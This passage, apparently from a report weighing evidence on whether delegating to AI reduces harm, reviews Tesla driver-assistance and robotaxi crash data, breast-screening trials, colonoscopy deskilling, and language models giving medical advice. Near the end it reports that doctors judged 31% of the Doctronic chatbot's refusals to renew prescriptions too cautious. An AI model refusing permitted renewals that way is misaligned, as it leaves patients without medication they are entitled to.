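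Crash counts leave out the crashes that drivers prevent by taking over. Two former Tesla workers who labeled video for training told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Such accounts show that these failures occur, but not how often, and the reporters did not see the footage.

### What insurers and regulators have found

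Insurers pay for crashes, so they have reason to care whether partial automation prevents them. According to Koopman, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety regards features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features, and Tesla's insurance losses are unremarkable in its data. Losses per car are a useful check because they cover all driving, with the system on or off. But they also depend on who buys the cars, so they can't rule out a benefit.

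The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has looked mainly for defects. It began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles, and in a 2023 recall Tesla changed the software to detect inattentive drivers better. By May 2026 NHTSA had four open investigations into the two systems, Reuters reported. One concerns whether the 2023 fix worked, another dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and a third failures in fog and sun glare, one of them fatal.

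Crash counts are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all such reports from the industry, but acknowledged that its drivers probably also cover the most miles with these systems. Tesla has the account of what happened redacted as confidential business information in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

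In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require mileage reports from every company and to say whether the agency had ever checked Tesla's claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA treats its crash reports as an early warning of defects and does not intend them for comparing companies.

### The robotaxis

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 using a modified version of FSD. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene, and others watched remotely. Former staff told Reuters that workers had spent months filming and labeling the streets of the service area, so the taxis' record may not carry over to places without that preparation. Tesla began removing the employees from the cars on 22 January 2026.

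Tesla's driverless mileage is still small. In July, its head of AI announced more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead put the total at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports since July 2025, of which 24 were driverless and 19 had monitors aboard. At least six of the driverless crashes came before the July announcement, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

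*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes the first crashes of Tesla's purpose-built taxi, many of them trivial. A human was supervising in half of them. They include contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph and with a pothole at 5 mph, but also a 53 mph collision with a car in Florida, for which the injury field is marked "unknown".

In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving the taxi. In four of those, the taxi had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. These crashes should count in the service's record, just as the work of Waymo's remote staff should count in Waymo's. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. The reports cover only crashes, so they would not include takeovers that ended safely.

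Tesla has become less secretive about at least some robotaxi crashes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's account of a September 2026 incident in Dallas, in which a taxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. NHTSA is also examining behavior that crash reports don't cover. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that the taxis speed in school zones. The agency opened the petition in October to decide whether to investigate.

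Tesla's driverless taxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, a rough rate of 12 per million miles (95% interval about 8 to 18). Waymo's raw rate, before the IIHS researchers removed minor incidents, was 7.4, but that was in other years and mostly other cities. A rate can't be calculated for the period when Tesla's taxis had monitors, because no public mileage figure matches the crash count.

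If Tesla's totals are right, its robotaxis' driverless crash rate fell from around 20 per million miles up to July to around 10 in August and September. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting worse because driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster.

This evidence doesn't show whether the taxis are safer than human drivers. Comparing injury crashes would be fairer than comparing all reported crashes, but the driverless taxis have had only one or two injury crashes. If there were two, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 3.6 per million miles, which includes both Waymo's rate of 0.67 and the rate of 1.69 for human drivers in the IIHS data.

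## AI in breast cancer screening

Breast screening has stronger randomized evidence in favor of delegating to AI than driving, policing or warfare. Waymo and Tesla, for example, did not randomly assign trips to a person or a computer, so much of the dispute about their records is over whether the comparison is fair. In the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, a team in southwest Sweden randomly divided the mammograms (breast X-rays) of about 106,000 women into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, software decided how many radiologists would read each scan. However, the trial provides much stronger evidence about finding cancers than about preventing harm.

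### One radiologist or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and in the trial's region the second can see what the first concluded. Either can refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also takes far more of radiologists' time, and many countries have too few radiologists. It is a demanding baseline for AI, and the comparison would differ where only one radiologist, or none, reads each scan.

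In the AI group, a commercial image-reading program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists displayed the marks only after reading the images without them. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the program had obviously raised a false alarm.

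A radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, using the AI as decision support. But the AI alone determined whether a second radiologist would also read the mammogram, and for about 92% of women, only one radiologist did.

The design avoids most of the problems in the driving comparisons. Only 172 of 106,106 women opted out, and those who took part didn't know which group they were in. The radiologists did know, because they could see the scores. But they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so those keenest to use AI could not choose to work with it.

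*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results from two years of follow-up.

| Outcome | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% interval) |
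|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | 1.09 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, so it largely avoided the usual trade-off between missed tumours and needless recalls. The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. Interim results for the first 80,000 women had already shown this reduction, which Lång and colleagues estimated at nearly five months of one radiologist's time.

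### Cancers that appear between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the scan. A fall in interval cancers means that fewer women became ill after a clear scan, whereas screening can detect more cancers without making any woman better off.

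The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release from The Lancet, overstates the finding when it says AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

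The researchers designed the trial to test only whether the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was at most 20% higher than with double reading. AI-supported screening narrowly met this non-inferiority standard, since the worst plausible result was 18% higher. The 20% margin is a value judgement. At the control group's rate, it would allow about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened, in return for saving radiologists' time. Still, matching two radiologists with little more than half the readings is an achievement, even if the AI prevented no interval cancers.

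Most encouragingly, the AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the control group. But a rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups at 0.49 to 1.08, which again includes no difference. Gommers and colleagues rightly present these counts as descriptive.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because many show no visible signs on the earlier scan. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers found visible signs in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, better human reading could have caught about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. A reduction of 11, or about 12%, would be a good result, but a trial would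 need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of that size.

Newer software may not help much with interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of an AI model gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with an earlier version. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

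### When finding more cancer does harm

Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime. This is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, for no benefit. It differs from a false alarm because the cancer is real. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers can estimate the number only by comparing groups.

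This complicates the trial's best-known result, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening. That share is called sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in this formula. If the AI had found its 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93 in each group, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%. About 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points therefore come from the extra detections alone, whether or not they helped anyone.

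Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomization should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer, so the 65 extra diagnoses must be a mixture of cancers found earlier, overdiagnosis and luck. If they are mostly cancers found earlier, later screening should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the published results cover only one round of screening.

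The types of cancer found give some evidence of whether the extra cancers were harmful. Of the 76 extra, 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and both groups had three low-grade cases in the milk ducts. There were 12 more high-grade cases, which often become invasive, and nine more of intermediate grade. The other 53 were invasive. They included ten triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, but also 33 of the lowest grade.

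*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit more than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is limited, because an invasive cancer that was never going to spread would also fit that description. The high-grade and triple-negative cases are better evidence of benefit. However, ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* notes that screening found more slow-growing invasive cancers in the AI group but no fewer of them appeared afterwards, which may point to overdiagnosis.

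Overdiagnosis may be uncommon in screening as a whole. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate that 3.7% of cancers found at screening are overdiagnosed, although other estimates vary widely. The rate could be higher among the extra cancers that AI finds, since two radiologists would probably not have flagged them.

MASAI also cannot show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Two years is too short, and breast cancer deaths are too rare in a group this size. Earlier treatment could plausibly reduce deaths, but the trial did not measure them.

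### What happens when radiologists choose

The German study PRAIM was four times as large as MASAI but not randomized. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use Vara's software for each one. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. It also raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear one of the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. A woman counted as screened with AI if at least one of her radiologists had used it.

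The worklist showed the "normal" tag before the radiologists chose which viewer to use. Some used the AI viewer for scans tagged normal and their old software for harder ones, partly because the old software had better tools for comparing images. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy scans, which made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis plan, reweighting the data so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and of scans tagged normal.

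| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 18% more |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

More than half of the gain in detection comes from the adjustment, and the claim that recalls did not rise depends entirely on it. The adjustment may well be right. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found an average difference of only 0.8%. But the interval around that figure ran from about −10% to 12%, so the method could still be off by a fair amount.

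PRAIM is useful mainly because it shows a gain in detection in ordinary practice, with 119 radiologists and five makes of equipment, whereas MASAI had one reading center and one make. It is poor evidence about false alarms. It also raises more concern about overdiagnosis, since in situ cancers made up about 60% of the extra detections, compared with 30% in MASAI. The 8% increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The paper has no results on interval cancers, and Vara is among its authors' affiliations.

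### Replacing a reader

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not directly test AI reading alone. The interim figures give an idea of what the radiologists contributed. The software put 490 women in its highest-risk group. Radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. If the software had recalled all 490 automatically, false alarms in the AI group could have risen by almost half, from 617 to as many as 918.

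The case for letting software clear low-risk scans by itself is stronger. Screening found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, who made up about three quarters of the AI group at that point. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among roughly 155,000 scans in the AI group that the software had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. But the radiologists knew the software had rated the scans low-risk and may have looked less carefully, so the true number of cancers could be higher.

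Studies in which AI replaces one of two readers are also encouraging. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that both radiologists in the study still read every scan, with the AI as an extra reader. The researchers worked out afterwards how each pair would have done. This allows a close comparison, but it cannot show whether a radiologist reads differently without a colleague to catch mistakes.

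Human readers can also undo some of the benefit. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used old scans from 50,000 British women and had 22 readers settle the cases where the AI and a human disagreed. Screening by the AI and a human was no worse than screening by two humans, within a 5% margin. The readers dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled the AI when it flagged some women who later turned out to have cancer.

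Some screening programmes already use AI. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third. These figures don't come from a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed. Randomized trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog.

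### Doctors after the AI arrives

These comparisons assume that the doctors would perform equally well if the AI had never been introduced, but a Polish study of colonoscopy suggests they might not. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

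Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

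The detection rate was 25.3% with the AI on and 22.4% with it off, so a hospital that compared AI-on days with AI-off days would conclude that the AI helped. But detection was lower than in the previous autumn even with the AI on, though this difference is not statistically significant after adjustment for the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it. If so, some randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit because AI has already made the doctors in their control groups worse.

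There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole drop. The study is a before-and-after comparison, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers filled the freed time from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

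The drop was also larger among the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Some of the drop may reflect a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, at almost exactly the same rate before and after, although there were too few to rule out a change.

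In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question what the finding means. They argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, which becomes dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

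*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one center for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI system, so this study doesn't settle the question either.

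The same problem could in principle affect MASAI, because the radiologists who read the control group's scans also read with AI on other days. If using AI had made them careless, the control group would have been an unfairly weak baseline. The detection rate shows no sign of this. They found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, the same rate that Lång and colleagues had taken from the existing screening programme when they planned the trial.

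## Language models giving medical advice

Almost anyone can ask a language model such as ChatGPT almost any medical question, whereas mammography software answers one question about one kind of image. Whether a language model lowers harm therefore depends on who asks and what they would have done without it. When a clinic gives its staff a model as a second opinion, the baseline is the same staff working without it. Someone ill at home might otherwise use a search engine, ask a relative or guess. When a model replaces the clinician, the baseline is whatever care the patient would otherwise have had.

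### Advising clinicians

The best evidence about patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In 2025 Penda gave about half of these officers a tool called AI Consult. At set points in a visit, it sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If the model finds no problem, the officer sees a green tick. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer may ignore, and a red alert blocks the screen until the officer has read it, but the officer still makes every decision.

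*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that without AI, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

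Most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed, perhaps because many coughs and fevers clear up regardless of treatment. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 4.3% of those treated without AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A 13% cut in errors therefore may not mean a 13% cut in harm. The physicians also judged each visit from the officer's notes, and a tool that prompts for fuller notes can make care look better without changing it. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study.

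Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a team mostly from outside Penda, then tested the tool in a randomized trial. Their paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, came out in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

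The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted estimate is 23% lower odds of failure. The two results probably differ because the trial randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. In Kawangware, officers with AI saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate is better because it accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, but its 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, AI Consult may have prevented as many as 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

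The notes improved, as they had in the earlier study. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

Officers often disregarded the advice, which may be one reason that better plans didn't clearly produce healthier patients. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of those unjustified choices must have been failures to follow good advice, which was a bigger problem here than automation bias.

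The baseline was also a demanding one. Penda had offered an earlier version of the tool since February 2024, and its staff used it in about 60% of visits, so many officers in the control group had probably learned from it. Korom and colleagues found signs of such learning. Over the course of their study, the share of AI-group visits that first triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the officers kept what they had learned, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. (The Polish colonoscopy study raised the opposite worry, that doctors who get used to AI do worse without it.)

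The trial was too small to detect changes in the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized. By one estimate that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to catch some serious mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart murmur without the tool's help. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the error might well not have shown up within 14 days.

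### Advising patients

A patient using a chatbot has to decide what to tell it and how to interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters by giving about 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asking them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use.

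Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third, which was no better than the control group. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the drop partly to users, who left out information or misread the answers. The models also focused too much on single words and gave inconsistent replies to similar symptoms.

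This trial has the right baseline for advice at home because it compares people with a chatbot to people without one. But its participants were healthy volunteers imagining an illness, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms better or worse. Newer models may also be better at asking for details users leave out, which would address one cause of the failure.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could judge how urgently someone needs care, starting within days of the launch. The researchers, at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 short cases and tried each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious. The service, then running on a version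 of GPT-5 mini, had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

The service rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. This figure drew wide attention, but it comes from only four of the 60 cases, and those four covered only an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check, the service recognized all 128 presentations of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

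Three physicians decided the study's correct answers, but no doctors, nurses or patients triaged the cases for comparison with ChatGPT Health, so the study cannot show whether the service raises or lowers harm. Telling a man with worsening asthma to see a doctor tomorrow is dangerous if he would otherwise have gone to the emergency department, but it may help him if he would otherwise have stayed at home all week.

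*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the same cases, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The error rate on the four emergency cases depended heavily on the answer format.

| Tested | Wording of the case | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
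|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Original, in 16 versions | One of four letters | 52% |
| Six newer models | Original, in one version | One of four letters | 17% |
| Six newer models | A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Six newer models | A patient's own words | One of four letters | 21% |

The answers themselves are less alarming than the 50% figure. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often put this advice in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. The models may also have given different advice when they could write freely, and the study's design can't fully separate that from the effect of the scoring.

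The two teams also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the missed emergencies "presentations that no experienced clinician would delay". A physician on the other team did not think the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, necessarily needed the emergency department. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's error rate falls to 5 in 32, or 16%, which is far below half but would still be worrying for a condition that can kill.

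Ramaswamy and colleagues found another fault that doesn't depend on this dispute. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line to people who mention suicide, but it did so in only four of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

Three newer models did better than ChatGPT Health, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested them on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Patients may find such errors hard to spot. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies 23 times and expressed high confidence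 each time.

### Models without a clinician

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model's medical advice could seriously harm someone who simply followed it. Its benchmark uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. In one, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it with extra drugs to dampen the reaction.

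For each case, three physicians scored a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefit to the patient outweighed the harm. The cases had 4,249 actions in total. Failing to recommend an action that scored 7 or more counts as an error of omission, while recommending one that scored 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error is severe if all three physicians rated the harm as severe and the error involves either omitting an action that scored 9 or recommending one that scored 1.

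By this standard, individual models made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering, mostly in May and June 2026. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so every model did better than inaction, though that is a weak comparison for anyone who could see a doctor.

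Wu and colleagues also tested 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 to consult, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians and models received the same kind of score, the F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones. A plan whose only recommendation is appropriate has perfect precision but poor recall, so its F1 is low.

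Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many of the models did alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual answers and the advice the model gave them. As in Nairobi, the clinicians lost much of the possible benefit by not taking the AI's advice.

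The scoring rewards plans that spell everything out, so it is too early to conclude that the models are safer than generalists. A physician who writes a short note may intend to explain the warning signs in person, but the grader, itself a language model, often counts anything unstated as an omission. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which physicians may not have thought they had to write down, although the instructions asked for a complete plan. Eight language models also drafted the initial list of possible actions, which may have favored answers that resemble a model's.

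These objections weaken the comparison with physicians more than they weaken the ranking of models, because all the models took the same test and the gap between 2.9% and 24.6% is large. For a patient with no clinician to check the advice, the choice of model could matter a lot.

### How written cases differ from care

Written cases can make models look more dangerous than they are because they end with the model's first answer. In a clinic, a pharmacist may question a prescription, a test result may correct a wrong diagnosis, and a patient who gets worse usually comes back. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 60% of the models' free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and that 37% asked the patient a question, but the models received no reply. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their error rates as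 rates of real injury. The Penda results show how much the two can differ, with treatment errors in more than half of visits but treatment failure in about 2%.

The same cases can also make models look safer than they are, because the person writing the case has already decided which facts matter. Half of the Mount Sinai cases included laboratory values or vital signs, which few people have at home. Adding them raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. The Stanford cases kept some of the messiness of real medicine, but reviewers filled in missing details when a case was too vague to grade. When Wu and colleagues made small changes that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse. In the Oxford trial, where ordinary people had to supply the facts, most of the models' apparent skill disappeared.

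The answer key can be wrong in either direction. The three physicians who graded the Mount Sinai cases agreed almost perfectly, but one of them had compiled the guidelines that all three used. A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose the same level of urgency as the official key in only six. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement among their experts, but they count scores of 7 and 9 as agreeing, even though omitting an action scored 7 is a mild error and omitting one scored 9 is a severe error. They partly make up for this by requiring unanimity before calling an error severe.

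### Prescription renewals in Utah

Following patients a model has treated is the surest way to learn how much harm it does without a doctor, and Utah may eventually provide that evidence. In January 2026 the state approved what Deseret News (2026) describes as the country's first state program to let an AI system take part legally in prescription renewals. A chatbot from the startup Doctronic questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions for up to 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The program excludes controlled drugs, and Doctronic left out injectable ones.

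Doctronic's prescription refill chatbot began as decision support, though news coverage often calls it autonomous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing every request seven months after the launch. The safety record from those months therefore reflects the chatbot's work combined with doctors' review.

In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those refusals. Overall, the first doctor to review a case agreed with the chatbot about 85% of the time. Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, though that figure came from a different task.

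Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts cases where either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information. This could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because nobody checked whether the first doctor had approved a renewal too easily. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

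The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no known serious harm after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in its reported disagreements between doctors and the chatbot as minor to moderate at most. This evidence is reassuring but weak. The agreement requires doctors to review the first 250 patients. Even if none of them comes to serious harm, the calculation used earlier for road deaths gives a highest plausible rate of 3/250, or 1.2%, which would be intolerable for routine refills.

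A drug that suited a patient last year may be dangerous once their kidneys fail or another doctor adds a new medicine. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the program. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the licensing board cited side effects and drug interactions, and that the program's oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors.

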